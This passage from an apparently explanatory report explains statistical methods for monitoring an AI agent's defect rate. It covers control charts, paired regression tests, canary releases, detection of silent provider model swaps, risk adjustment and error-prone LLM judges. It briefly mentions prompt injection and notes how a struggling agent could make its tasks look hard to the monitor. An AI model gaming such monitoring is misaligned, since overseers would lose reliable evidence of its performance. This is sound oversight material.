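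*R/ecoDesign.R*, the source code of a statistics package for economic design, includes a textbook example. A shift of two standard deviations occurs every 20 hours on average and cuts profit from $110 an hour to $10. A sample costs $1 plus 10 cents an item, and each item takes a minute to measure. A false alarm costs $50, and a real fault costs $25 and takes an hour to find.

The cheapest design for these inputs takes a sample of five items about every 49 minutes, sets limits 2.99 standard deviations from the centre, and costs $10.37 an hour. Sampling half as often raises the cost to $11.29, and sampling twice as often raises it to $11.41, so an interval that is off by a factor of two adds only about 10%. The process stays in its shifted state for an average of 1.55 hours per fault, including one hour spent searching for the cause. Once sampling is reasonably frequent, speeding up that search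 therefore helps more than improving the chart.

In *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017) showed that Lorenzen and Vance's formula is inaccurate for charts that carry evidence from one sample to the next. Lorenzen and Vance had claimed that it worked for any chart, given its two average run lengths, but it always uses the zero-state delay, as if every shift were present when the chart starts. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi compared the formula's results with simulated costs for EWMA charts in 36 test cases. The formula was off by up to 21% when the newest sample had a weight of 0.05, and by at most 3% when the weight was 0.4.

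The error matters more when someone uses the formula to choose the chart. With the control limit fixed, using the formula to pick the EWMA weight led to designs that cost 0.2% to 46% more than the best ones. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi recommend simulating about 10,000 cycles instead. They say a similar analysis applies to CUSUM charts but give no figures for them. The effect is probably smaller in the running example, where the state of the CUSUM before the shift changes the delay only modestly.

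A simpler calculation may be enough for an agent. Suppose that a review costs $1, that each extra defect costs $50, and that something doubles the defect rate from 5% to 10% about once every 90 days. If false alarms stay at one per 234 days, their cost is the same for every review budget and can be left out. The daily cost of n reviews is then approximately

$$n + \frac{\$50 \times 50 \times \text{delay in days}}{90}.$$

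| Reviews a day | Mean delay in days | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 6.9 | $217 |
| 50 | 4.2 | $166 |
| 70 | 3.2 | $159 |
| 100 | 2.4 | $167 |
| 200 | 1.4 | $238 |

Total cost is lowest at about 70 reviews a day, but anything from 50 to 100 costs nearly the same. If each defect cost $200 instead of $50, the best number would rise to about 155. At $50 per defect, a one-day delay in verdicts adds $28 a day, so the operator could pay up to $28 a day to remove the delay.

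All these models are limited by their inputs, because few operators know how often their agent's error rate will shift, by how much, or what an average defect costs. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* describes the choice as a trade-off between the cost of sampling and repairs and the cost of defective units. For an agent, the cost of defective units is often the hardest to estimate, since a bad answer may cost nothing if the user ignores it and a great deal if the user acts on it. Because total cost is nearly flat around its minimum, a rough estimate of the costs will usually still lead to a budget that is not much more expensive than the best one.

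### Reviewing more after a worrying result

When reviewers check a fixed fraction of outputs, they do most of their reviews on days when nothing is wrong. In 1988, Reynolds and colleagues proposed instead that the time to the next sample depend on the latest result. Their chart has a warning limit inside its control limit. If a point falls within the warning limit, the operator waits longer than usual before sampling again, and if it falls between the two limits, the operator samples sooner.

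Statisticians use the average time to signal to compare a chart whose samples are unevenly spaced with an ordinary one, because the uneven spacing rules out comparing average run lengths. *Anomaly Detection for Compositional Data using VSI MEWMA control chart* (2022) explains that the average time to signal is the average run length multiplied by the average interval between samples, and that a fair comparison gives both charts the same average time to a false alarm.

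*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) applies the idea to the CUSUM. In this version, the score can go below zero instead of restarting there, and the operator then skips outputs while the score climbs back to zero by a small fixed amount per skipped output. The skip is longer when the latest results gave stronger evidence against a shift.

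In the running example, reviewers can apply this to the chart in which a defect adds 13 points, a good output subtracts one and the alarm comes at 110. When the score is zero, they check one output. If it is good, they skip the next 30. If it is defective, they check every output until the score falls below zero, and then skip 30. A stable agent needs about 3.3 reviews between skips, so reviewers still check 10% of its outputs on average.

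| True defect rate | Mean days to an alarm, 10% of outputs picked at random | Mean days to an alarm, with skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no shift) | 232 | 235 |
| 7.5% | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The chart needs as many reviews to signal as before (about 240 for a rise to 10%), but reviewers complete them sooner. After the shift, defects keep the score above zero much of the time, so reviewers check a far larger share of the agent's outputs.

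Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that, for any limit on the share of observations taken before the shift, their chart comes as close as possible to the shortest worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. In their numerical comparisons, it did significantly better than skipping outputs at random. The operator can set the threshold to control false alarms and, separately, the length of the skip to control the workload.

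The rule is harder to follow than reviewing a fixed 10% of outputs, because reviewers need the verdict on one output before they know whether to review the next, and an agent with 1,000 tasks a day finishes one every minute and a half. Reviewers can instead work through each day's log in order, but they then have to wait until the end of the day to start. A rise in the error rate to 7.5% would then take about three and a half days to detect, still less than half the delay of the fixed scheme.

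The workload also becomes uneven. A single defect when the score is zero leads to about 47 further reviews on average, even if the agent is stable, and after a real shift reviewers may have to check several hundred outputs in a day. A team with a fixed number of reviewers would fall behind when the reviews matter most, unless it can add people or use an automated judge. Finally, the rule makes reviewers check long runs of consecutive outputs, which are more likely than randomly chosen ones to share a task type or a temporary fault. The calculation assumes that outputs are independent, so the real chart may give false alarms more often than the table shows.

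## What should be done when the time of a change is known?

The charts described so far are designed to detect a shift that could begin on any day. When a team edits a prompt, replaces a tool or moves to a new model version, it knows when the agent changed and can compare the two versions directly, often before any user sees the new one.

### The same tasks before and after

A reference suite is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which the team runs repeatedly to compare the agent with its earlier self. Suppose the suite has 1,000 tasks, of which the old version fails 50 and the new version fails 65. Task by task, the results look like this:

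| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 930 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 45 |

An analyst who sees only the totals compares 5.0% with 6.5%. If these came from two separate samples of tasks, the 1.5-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.04 percentage points. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good, would be about 0.15. Most analysts would attribute the difference to chance.

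But both versions attempted the same tasks, and 975 of them gave the same result twice. The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that only the other tasks bear on which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each of the 25 tasks that changed was as likely to change in one direction as in the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 is

$$2\sum_{k=20}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{25} \approx 0.004.$$

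The same 1,000 tasks now give strong evidence that the new version is worse. Pairing removes the noise from some tasks being harder than others and halves the standard error to 0.5 points.

### How small a loss the paired test can detect

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used a one-sided version of this test, which detects only losses, to check whether methods that make language models cheaper to run also make them less accurate. Most of these methods were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The team tested versions of four open models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, leaving out the maths benchmark for the largest model.

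Three tests combined the benchmarks in different ways. One pooled all the questions, one used the benchmark with the most significant drop, and one (Fisher's method) combined the p-values of the separate benchmarks. A version counted as degraded if any of the three p-values was below 5%. The table shows some of the results, with the p-value of the pooled test.

| Model and change | Scores that flipped | Change in accuracy, in points | p-value |
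|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command run again | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, different hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit numbers | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | −0.29 | 0.025 |

The last row is their main result, a 0.3-point drop that the test classifies as a real loss. The evidence for it is modest. The other two p-values were 0.046 and 0.076, and a rule that accepts a significant result from any of three tests can give false alarms up to 15% of the time. Correcting for three tests raises the smallest p-value to 0.075.

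By the same rule, a smaller drop of 0.11 points also counts as a degradation, although its pooled p-value was 0.21. That result came largely from one benchmark of 1,192 questions, where 17 answers became wrong and 4 became right. Kübler and colleagues tested 17 versions, so it would not be surprising if one were flagged by chance. The evidence for the 0.79-point drop is much stronger, and a rule of thumb that ignores losses under two points would have missed it.

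The test also seems to have exposed a software bug. The 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 18% instead of 57%, but did far better in a spot check with different serving software.

An operator can use their formula for the test's power to choose the size of a suite. Let φ be the share of tasks whose result flips and d the true rise in the defect rate. For a 90% chance of detecting the rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the suite needs about

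$$N \approx \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,\varphi}{d^2}$$

tasks. With 2.5% of results flipping and a rise of 1.5 points, that is about 950 tasks. Without pairing, each version would have to attempt about 4,100. The formula also puts the headline result in proportion, because even with more than 20,000 questions, the pooled test would detect a true drop of 0.29 points only about 64% of the time.

### Noise and blind spots in the suite

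Some results can change between runs even when the model hasn't. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice, 331 scores changed, nearly all of them in maths. Small rounding differences can change one word of a long answer and everything after it. An agent's results will probably change more often if it takes many steps and calls outside tools.

These extra flips weaken the test, though they don't bias it, because they go equally often in both directions. If 30 tasks newly fail and 15 newly pass, the net loss is still 15 tasks, but the two-sided p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.036. Running each task several times and comparing average scores reduces this noise. Kübler and colleagues provide a version of the test for scores other than pass or fail.

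They also suggest removing tasks that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Dropping them nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two quantized versions produced. This seems sensible for small numerical changes to a model but riskier for an agent, because a broken search tool could make it fail the tasks it used to pass every time.

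A suite can also go out of date or lack the kinds of tasks that a new prompt handles badly. A good result on it is therefore a reason to try the new version on real work, but only on a small share at first.

### Releasing to a small share of traffic

Software companies call this a canary test. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix runs one. The system randomly assigns a small group of users to either the new version or a copy of the old one, and engineers stop the release if the new version does worse. After its products degraded, Anthropic also adopted gradual rollouts, with soak periods before wider release.

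Netflix's earlier system used ordinary statistical tests, which are valid when run once at a time fixed in advance. Lindon and colleagues found that developers ran them several times during an experiment, hoping to catch problems early and stop a bad release quickly. The risk of a false alarm grows with each look. For a test at the 5% level that stops at the first significant result, the risk is about 14% with five equally spaced looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

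Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a test that stays valid however often anyone looks. Suppose the agent's operator sends 10% of the daily tasks to the new version. Reviewers check all 100 of those and 100 of the old version's. If the versions are equally good, each defect that the reviewers find is equally likely to come from either. Let n be the number of defects so far and s the number from the new version. The test compares the probability of this split if every possible share of defects is equally plausible beforehand with its probability if the share is exactly one half:

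$$B_n = \frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{s}}.$$

The operator stops the release when B reaches 20 and the new version has more defects. If the versions are equally good, the expected value of B is always 1. A quantity that can't go below zero and keeps an expected value of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole release, even if the operator checks B after every review.

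If the new version fails 20% of its tasks, a typical first day gives 20 defects against 5 for the old version. B is 24, so the operator can stop that evening. If the new version fails 10%, a typical result after six days is 60 defects against 30, which gives a B of 20.2. An ordinary test planned for day 3 would typically compare 30 defects with 15, giving a p-value of 0.036. In this case, being able to check at any time roughly doubles the data needed.

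Limiting the new version to 10% of traffic is still worthwhile. If the defect rate doubles, the limited release produces only about 30 extra defects in six days, whereas a full release monitored by the CUSUM produced about 120 before the alarm. However, the limited release requires reviewing about 1,200 outputs instead of 240.

Comparing the versions side by side also protects against changes in the work itself, which comparing this week with last week does not. Lindon and Malek borrow an example from Wald in which two guns fire at a target together in gusty wind. The wind changes the chance of a hit from shot to shot, but it affects both guns equally. Likewise, a batch of hard tasks on Monday raises the number of defects in both versions. If it raises both rates in the same proportion, each defect is still equally likely to come from either of two equally good versions.

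If the new version is fine, the test will probably never stop by itself, so Lindon and colleagues add a second rule that ends the experiment once the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The rule also gives a maximum number of observations, so the team can plan how long a release will take.

*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments*, a 2022 paper on such tests, shows that Netflix's canary tests finish sooner when the analysis adjusts for other information about each device. An agent's operator could adjust for the type of task in the same way.

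### Starting the CUSUM part-way up

After a full release, the operator goes back to the CUSUM. A CUSUM that starts at zero is no more sensitive on the day after a release than on any other day, although faults are more likely then. In 1982 Lucas and Crosier proposed giving the chart a head start, so that it begins above zero, usually halfway to its threshold.

In the running example, the alarm threshold is 110 points, so the head start is 55. The table gives the mean number of days from the release to an alarm.

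| Defect rate after the release | Starting at 0 | Starting at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no shift) | 232 | 223 |
| 7.5% | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The head start shortens the time to a false alarm by only 4%, because a healthy agent's score usually drifts back to zero in about two days, after which the head start makes no difference. But the score gets a new head start at every release, and each one adds about 0.04 false alarms. A team that releases every two weeks will therefore get about one extra false alarm a year, on top of the usual one or two. The extra alarms also come just after a release, when people are most ready to believe them and might withdraw a good version.

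The value of the head start depends on how often releases go wrong. For a release that doubles the defect rate, the head start prevents nearly 50 extra defects. If one release in ten is that bad, the team avoids about 125 defects for each additional false alarm. The head start adds little if bad releases are very rare or a canary test has already caught them. It also doesn't help detect faults that appear weeks later.

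### When to reset the baseline

After an intended change, the operator also has to decide whether the chart's baseline, p0, still applies. The answer depends on what the direct comparison showed:

- **The new version is better.** The operator should set a new baseline, because the old one would hide a later return to 5%. The old limits can stay in place for the 20 days or so that a new estimate takes.
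- **There is no clear difference.** The old baseline should stay. It rests on more data, and every new estimate brings its own error.
- **The new version is worse, but the team keeps it.** This may happen when a new model is much cheaper. The chart needs a new baseline, or it will keep raising alarms about a loss that the team has accepted. The team should record the size of the loss and who accepted it.
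- **The reviewers' standard has changed.** The old rate no longer measures the same thing. Scoring some old outputs by the new standard will show how much of any jump comes from the reviewers.

Xie makes a related point about statements of a model's confidence, whose guarantees a team may need to suspend and rebuild after a change.

The obvious shortcut is to reset at every release, but this can hide a series of small losses. Suppose each release makes 9 tasks in the suite newly fail and 6 newly pass. The one-sided p-value is 0.30, so nobody objects, and the operator sets a new baseline. After ten such releases, the agent fails 80 tasks instead of 50. No single comparison gave a warning, and the chart's limits rose along with the defects. If the tenth version is compared with the first, the loss is plain. With 50 tasks newly failing and 20 newly passing, for example, the p-value is below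 0.001. (The moving baseline that Helm and colleagues simulated largely hid a gradual decline in the same way.)

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug can win approval by showing that it is no more than a set margin worse than an existing one. If each trial uses the most recently approved drug for comparison, the losses can add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical software that classifies patients. They measured accuracy by the share of sick patients the software detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching roles each time. The permitted loss was 5 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version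 consistently let both measures decline. Policies that required each update to perform acceptably against every approved version limited the decline.

Resetting did better in another simulation, where updates went through long periods of improvement and decline. The policy that compared each update only with the last version had the best average accuracy, because its tests were less strict and approved good updates sooner. The worst policy compared every update with the original version, which let later updates lose most of what earlier ones had gained.

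For an agent, it seems best to let the chart's baseline move after a real improvement, but to keep the suite results of the first version and the best version and compare every candidate with both. Feng and colleagues also require evidence that any loss from an update is small, whereas McNemar's test requires evidence that a loss occurred. In the example with 9 new failures and 6 new passes, the p-value of 0.30 doesn't show that the release was harmless, because the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 0.9 points.

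### When the provider changes the model

A team that uses a provider's model through an API, an interface for programs, may not know when the model changes, because the provider can alter it without notice. Several recent tests try to detect such changes and establish when they happened.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a model has changed between two periods. Each request sends the letter "x" and asks for one token, a word or part of a word. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages them over several requests in each period and compares the averages. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In the laboratory,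 the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 or more for two older methods.

They monitored 189 API endpoints, each serving one model from one provider, for up to about four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. None of the four providers they asked confirmed a change; two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Their method also works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints they could reach did so.

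A later method needs only the output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by d, it picks the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}},$$

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. When d is zero, the model picks each token half the time. At a temperature of 0.01, a shift of only 0.05 in d raises the probability of the first token to 99.3%. A tiny change to the model therefore makes one of the two answers disappear. The method asks five such prompts three times each and compares the answers with earlier ones.

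Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider's public changelog confirmed that at one of these endpoints, requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The rate is nearly three times that of the earlier study, though the endpoints and the alarm rules also differed.

Other tests address different versions of the problem. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of text generated on different dates, and its method can also detect subtle prompt injection, in which someone slips hidden instructions into the model's input. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API with a trusted copy of the model. It covers the case where a dishonest provider substitutes another model on only some requests, and its prompts look like ordinary traffic so that the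 provider can't single them out. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for relays, which are services that forward requests to someone else's model.

All these tests detect changes in the model's output, which may not affect the agent's defect rate. In the experiments of Kübler and colleagues, storing the 8B model's numbers in 8 bits made 1,095 right answers wrong and 1,106 wrong answers right, so the model had clearly changed but was no less accurate. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a change in how the API converted tokens to text, because the probabilities stayed the same. An operator who treated every such alarm as a degradation would spend a lot of time looking for faults that don't exist.

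The alarm is useful mainly for showing when a change occurred. The operator can run the reference suite that day, compare the results task by task with the last run, and restart the CUSUM with a head start. The team must have saved the earlier results for this comparison, since the old model may no longer be available. A lack of alarms doesn't show that the agent is working properly, because a test of the model's first token can't detect a broken search tool or an outdated document.

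## Which features of agent data make the standard charts misleading?

The delays and false alarm rates given so far assume that every reviewed output has the same chance of being defective, regardless of whether the others were defective. They also assume that the operator knows p0 exactly and that reviewers never make mistakes. Data from real agents violate all of these assumptions, and some of the violations make false alarms ten times as frequent.

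### Harder tasks can look like a worse agent

Suppose that 80% of an agent's tasks are easy, with a defect rate of 2%, and 20% are hard, with a rate of 17%. The overall rate is 5%. If a new customer's work raises the share of hard tasks to 40%, the overall rate rises to 8%, although the agent handles each kind of task as well as before. The CUSUM from the running example signals after about 5.5 days on average and the p-chart after about ten, and an engineer starts looking for a fault in the agent when only the mix of tasks has changed.

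Surgeons have the same problem, because some take on sicker patients. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. They used the first two years of data to predict each patient's risk of dying within 30 days, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%. An ordinary CUSUM, which ignored these differences, signalled that the trainee surgeons were unusually good and one experienced surgeon unusually bad. But the trainees had been given the easier patients, and both signals disappeared when the chart accounted for each patient's risk.

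The risk-adjusted CUSUM gives each output a score that depends on p_t, the predicted chance of a defect on that task. It tests whether the odds of a defect, p_t/(1 − p_t), have been multiplied by some factor R. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give the scores as

$$\ln\frac{R}{1-p_t+Rp_t}\ \text{ for a defect}, \qquad \ln\frac{1}{1-p_t+Rp_t}\ \text{ for a good output}.$$

The scores add up from one output to the next, and the total restarts at zero as usual. With R at 2, they are:

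| Task | Defect | Good output |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (predicted rate 2%) | +0.67 | −0.02 |
| Hard (predicted rate 17%) | +0.54 | −0.16 |

A defect adds more to the total on an easy task than on a hard one, and a good output subtracts eight times as much on a hard task as on an easy one. While the agent performs as predicted, the total tends to fall whatever the mix of tasks.

Another remedy is to keep a separate chart for each type of task. The next table compares the two remedies with the ordinary CUSUM. All three give a false alarm about every 232 days with the original mix of tasks. The figures come from the approximate formulas for the CUSUM.

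| What changes | Ordinary CUSUM, mean days to an alarm | Risk-adjusted CUSUM | Two separate charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks rise to 40%, agent unchanged | 5.5 | 150 | 170 |
| Odds of a defect double on every task | 3.5 | 3.2 | about 4 |
| Odds double on hard tasks only | 8.1 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Odds double on every task, hard tasks fall to 5% | 160 | 5.1 | about 6 |

In the last row, the agent has become much worse, but its work has become easier, so the overall defect rate is still 5.2%. The ordinary chart almost completely misses the deterioration. Separate charts do best when only one type of task is affected, and they show the engineer which type it is. The risk-adjusted chart gives somewhat more false alarms when hard tasks rise to 40% of the mix, because a hard task provides more evidence either way. If the new mix looks permanent, the operator should recalculate the threshold.

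A threshold copied from surgery would also give the operator false alarms too often. Steiner and Woodall use 2.9 for an expected death rate of 5%, which gives a false alarm about every 1,300 patients. A surgeon may take several years to treat that many patients, but an agent's reviewers check 1,300 outputs in 13 days.

Many hospitals use a simpler plot of expected deaths minus observed deaths. This plot never resets, so a surgeon's earlier good results can hide later failures. In one of Steiner and Woodall's simulations, six patients in a row died just before the hundredth operation. At that point, the risk-adjusted CUSUM was above its limit in every run, while the simpler plot was outside its limits in only 32% of runs.

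An operator who prefers a daily p-chart can plot an adjusted defect rate, which Gomon and colleagues calculate by multiplying p0 by the ratio of observed to expected defects. If 40 of the day's 100 reviewed tasks are hard, the expected number of defects is 8. A day with 12 defects then has an adjusted rate of 7.5%, which doesn't raise an alarm.

Risk adjustment depends on accurate predictions. The score that Steiner and colleagues used left out some real risks, including how difficult the patient's arteries were to operate on. They note that this difficulty is partly the surgeon's judgement, and that a surgeon who exaggerated it would always seem to do better than predicted. An agent's operator should therefore grade a task's difficulty from the request, before the agent starts work. If the grade depended on how many steps the agent took, an agent that had started to struggle would make its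 own tasks look hard.

Handovers can also distort the comparison. When a trainee's operation developed serious problems, a senior surgeon took over and the case was recorded as the senior surgeon's. An agent that passes its hardest tasks to a person will likewise look better than it is unless the operator also counts those handovers.

### Outputs that fail together

An agent often produces several outputs in one session with a user. If it misreads a file at the start, every later output may be wrong. Xie argues that statisticians should treat the whole interaction as the unit of analysis, because each response depends on earlier prompts, retrieved documents and tool results.

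Suppose reviewers read 20 whole sessions a day, each with five outputs, and that the results of two outputs in the same session have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the daily defect rate is then larger than the binomial formula predicts by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1 + 4\times 0.3 = 2.2,$$

where m is the number of outputs per session and ρ is the correlation. The 100 reviewed outputs are worth only about 45 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the daily rate is 3.2 percentage points instead of 2.2.

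How many extra false alarms this causes depends on how the defects cluster. For example, the correlation is 0.3 if three sessions in ten pass or fail as a whole and the outputs in the other sessions are independent. The p-chart with its threshold of 12 defects then gives a false alarm about every 23 days, compared with every 234 days when all outputs are independent. The CUSUM also gives more false alarms, because one failed session can add 65 points. By a rough calculation, they come every two or three weeks.

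In 2002, David Laney proposed a version of the p-chart for data that vary more than the binomial distribution predicts. It is called the p′-chart (p-prime). For each day of the baseline period, the operator works out how many binomial standard deviations that day's rate was from the average. If the outputs are independent, these values have a standard deviation of about 1. Laney estimates the actual figure, σ_z, by taking the average absolute difference between successive days' values and dividing it by 1.128. The limits then become

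$$p_0 \pm 3\,\sigma_z\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

Here σ_z is about 1.48, so the upper limit rises from 11.5% to 14.7% and an alarm requires 15 defects. False alarms then come about every 90 days. That is much better than every 23 days but still short of 234, because a few failed sessions can produce a very high count. The wider limits also slow detection. If the defect rate doubles, the chart takes about 6.4 days to signal, compared with 3.4 for the original chart on independent outputs.

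The p′-chart is most useful for large samples. Suppose an automated judge checks all 1,000 daily outputs, and the agent's true error rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one percentage point, perhaps because requests are messier on some days. An ordinary p-chart's limits would be so narrow at that sample size that it would give a false alarm about every three weeks. With 100 reviews a day, this would matter much less, because sampling noise would be more than twice as large as the day-to-day variation.

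Laney's method treats all the variation in the baseline as normal. If a search tool failed several times during that period, the limits widen and the chart will tend to miss similar failures later. Operators should remove known faults from the baseline before calculating σ_z.

It is usually better to avoid the problem by choosing outputs differently. If the agent's 1,000 daily outputs come from 200 sessions and reviewers pick 100 outputs at random, few will share a session. The design effect is only about 1.12, so the sample is about as informative as 89 independent outputs. Taking at most one output per session entirely removes the dependence that comes from shared sessions, but not the dependence caused by an outage that affects every session for an hour. Reviewers may also still need to read the rest of a session to judge one output. When every output must be charted, an operator can use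 a CUSUM whose scores account for the previous result, as Mousavi and Reynolds did.

### A baseline that is slightly wrong

An estimate of p0 from twenty days of reviews can easily be half a percentage point off. The table shows how often each chart gives a false alarm if the operator has set it for a 5% defect rate but the agent's actual stable rate is different.

| True stable rate | p-chart, mean days to a false alarm | CUSUM, mean days to a false alarm |
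|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 550 | 760 |
| 5% | 234 | 232 |
| 5.5% | 114 | 86 |
| 6% | 60 | 38 |

The CUSUM is more sensitive to error in the baseline estimate because it is better at detecting small shifts, and a baseline set too low produces the same signal as a small rise in the error rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many baseline reviews, or 80 days' worth.

Ross and colleagues need no baseline rate because they apply Fisher's exact test at each possible time of change. The test calculates how likely it is that chance alone would split the defects so unevenly between the periods before and after that time. In the eight-day series used earlier, reviewers found 18 defects in the first four days and 39 in the last four. If nothing had changed, each of the 57 defects would be equally likely to fall in either half, and the chance of 18 or fewer in the first half would be about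 0.003. Because the method tries many splits and picks the one least likely to arise by chance, its alarm threshold has to allow for the number of splits tried.

Ross and colleagues found these thresholds by simulating a million sequences with a defect rate of 50%, where false alarms are most frequent. The test is therefore a little too cautious at lower rates. When they set it for an ARL0 of 500 outputs, it gave a false alarm about every 620 to 640 outputs at a defect rate of 5%, and about every 1,000 at 1%.

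When p0 is unknown, the test is slow to detect early shifts. For a rise from 10% to 20%, it took about 163 outputs to signal if the shift came after 50 outputs, and about 56 if it came after 300, compared with 44 for a CUSUM designed using both true rates. But for a rise from 10% to 30% after 50 outputs, the test took about 42 outputs, while a CUSUM wrongly designed for a rise from 20% to 40% took 70. That comparison somewhat favors the test, because setting the CUSUM's baseline too high also made its false alarms much rarer. No method that estimates the baseline from the agent's own data can show whether the agent was already faulty when monitoring began.

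An operator who can't estimate p0 precisely may still be confident that it is below some ceiling. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give charts with a guaranteed ARL0 in this situation. An e-detector is a running score M, never negative, with the property that

$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

for every rule τ for deciding when to stop, as long as the process hasn't changed. If the operator raises an alarm when M reaches 23,400, the expected score at the alarm is at least 23,400. The expected number of outputs before the alarm must then be at least 23,400 as well, which is 234 days of reviews.

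One way to build such a score is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a long-established alternative to the CUSUM:

$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1).$$

To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, L_t is 2 for a defect and 0.947 for a good output. This works like a series of bets in which a gambler adds a new dollar to the money already at stake before each review and bets all of it that the agent has become worse. The bet is fair if the true defect rate is 5%, and the gambler loses on average if the rate is lower. In either case, after t reviews the gambler has put in t dollars and can't expect to have more than that.

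The guarantee adds little delay here. By a standard approximation, this chart takes about 2.8 days to detect a rise to 10%, compared with 2.4 for the CUSUM. If the operator sets the ceiling at 6% instead of 5%, the delay increases to about 4.4 days, but false alarms are at least 234 days apart on average for any stable rate up to 6%. With the CUSUM, they are 38 days apart on average if the true rate is 6%.

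Shin and colleagues also extend the method to results that are not simply pass or fail. Their main example is the Cleveland Cavaliers' points difference in each basketball game. They assumed only that no game's difference was more than 80 points and that the average before any improvement was at most −1. Their chart detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. An operator could use the same approach for outputs graded from 0 to 1.

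These charts don't require outputs to be independent, but they can still mislead when applied to every output in a session. The bet is fair only if the chance that the next output is defective, given everything seen so far, is at most the ceiling. In a session where outputs fail together, the output after a defect is far more than 5% likely to be defective too. The operator would still have to review one output per session or score each session as a unit. Someone also has to choose the ceiling. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require one when the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and may belong to the same class.

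### Judges that make mistakes

Many operators use a second language model to judge the agent's outputs, because human review is expensive. Suppose this judge catches 80% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. If the true defect rate is p, the share of outputs it flags is

$$0.80\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.75\,p.$$

The baseline of 5% therefore looks like 8.75%, and a doubling to 10% looks like a rise to only 12.5%. Because the shift is smaller and the noise is greater, an operator who wants to catch the doubling within a week, with false alarms still about 234 days apart, needs about 69 judged outputs a day instead of 26. The operator can recover the true rate by subtracting 0.05 from the observed rate and dividing by 0.75, but this doesn't restore the lost information.

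An imperfect judge may still be worth using, since it can check every output. When it judges all 1,000 outputs each day, a CUSUM set for its flag rates detects the doubling in about 0.8 days, compared with 2.4 days for 100 perfect human reviews a day.

Most of the loss comes from false flags. If the judge missed 20% of defects but never flagged a good output, the operator would need only about 1.3 times as many outputs as with perfect verdicts. If the judge caught every defect but still flagged 5% of good outputs, the operator would need 1.8 times as many. False flags are even more damaging when defects are rare. If the true rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the original judge's flag rate rises only from 5.4% to 5.75%, and the operator needs about 14 times as many outputs as with perfect verdicts.

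A change in the judge can also look like a change in the agent. If an update makes the judge stricter, so that it flags 9% of good outputs instead of 5%, the flag rate rises from 8.75% to about 12.5%. Doubling the agent's defect rate would have almost the same effect. If the judge instead gets worse at spotting defects and catches only 40% of them, the flag rate falls to 6.75% and the agent seems to have improved.

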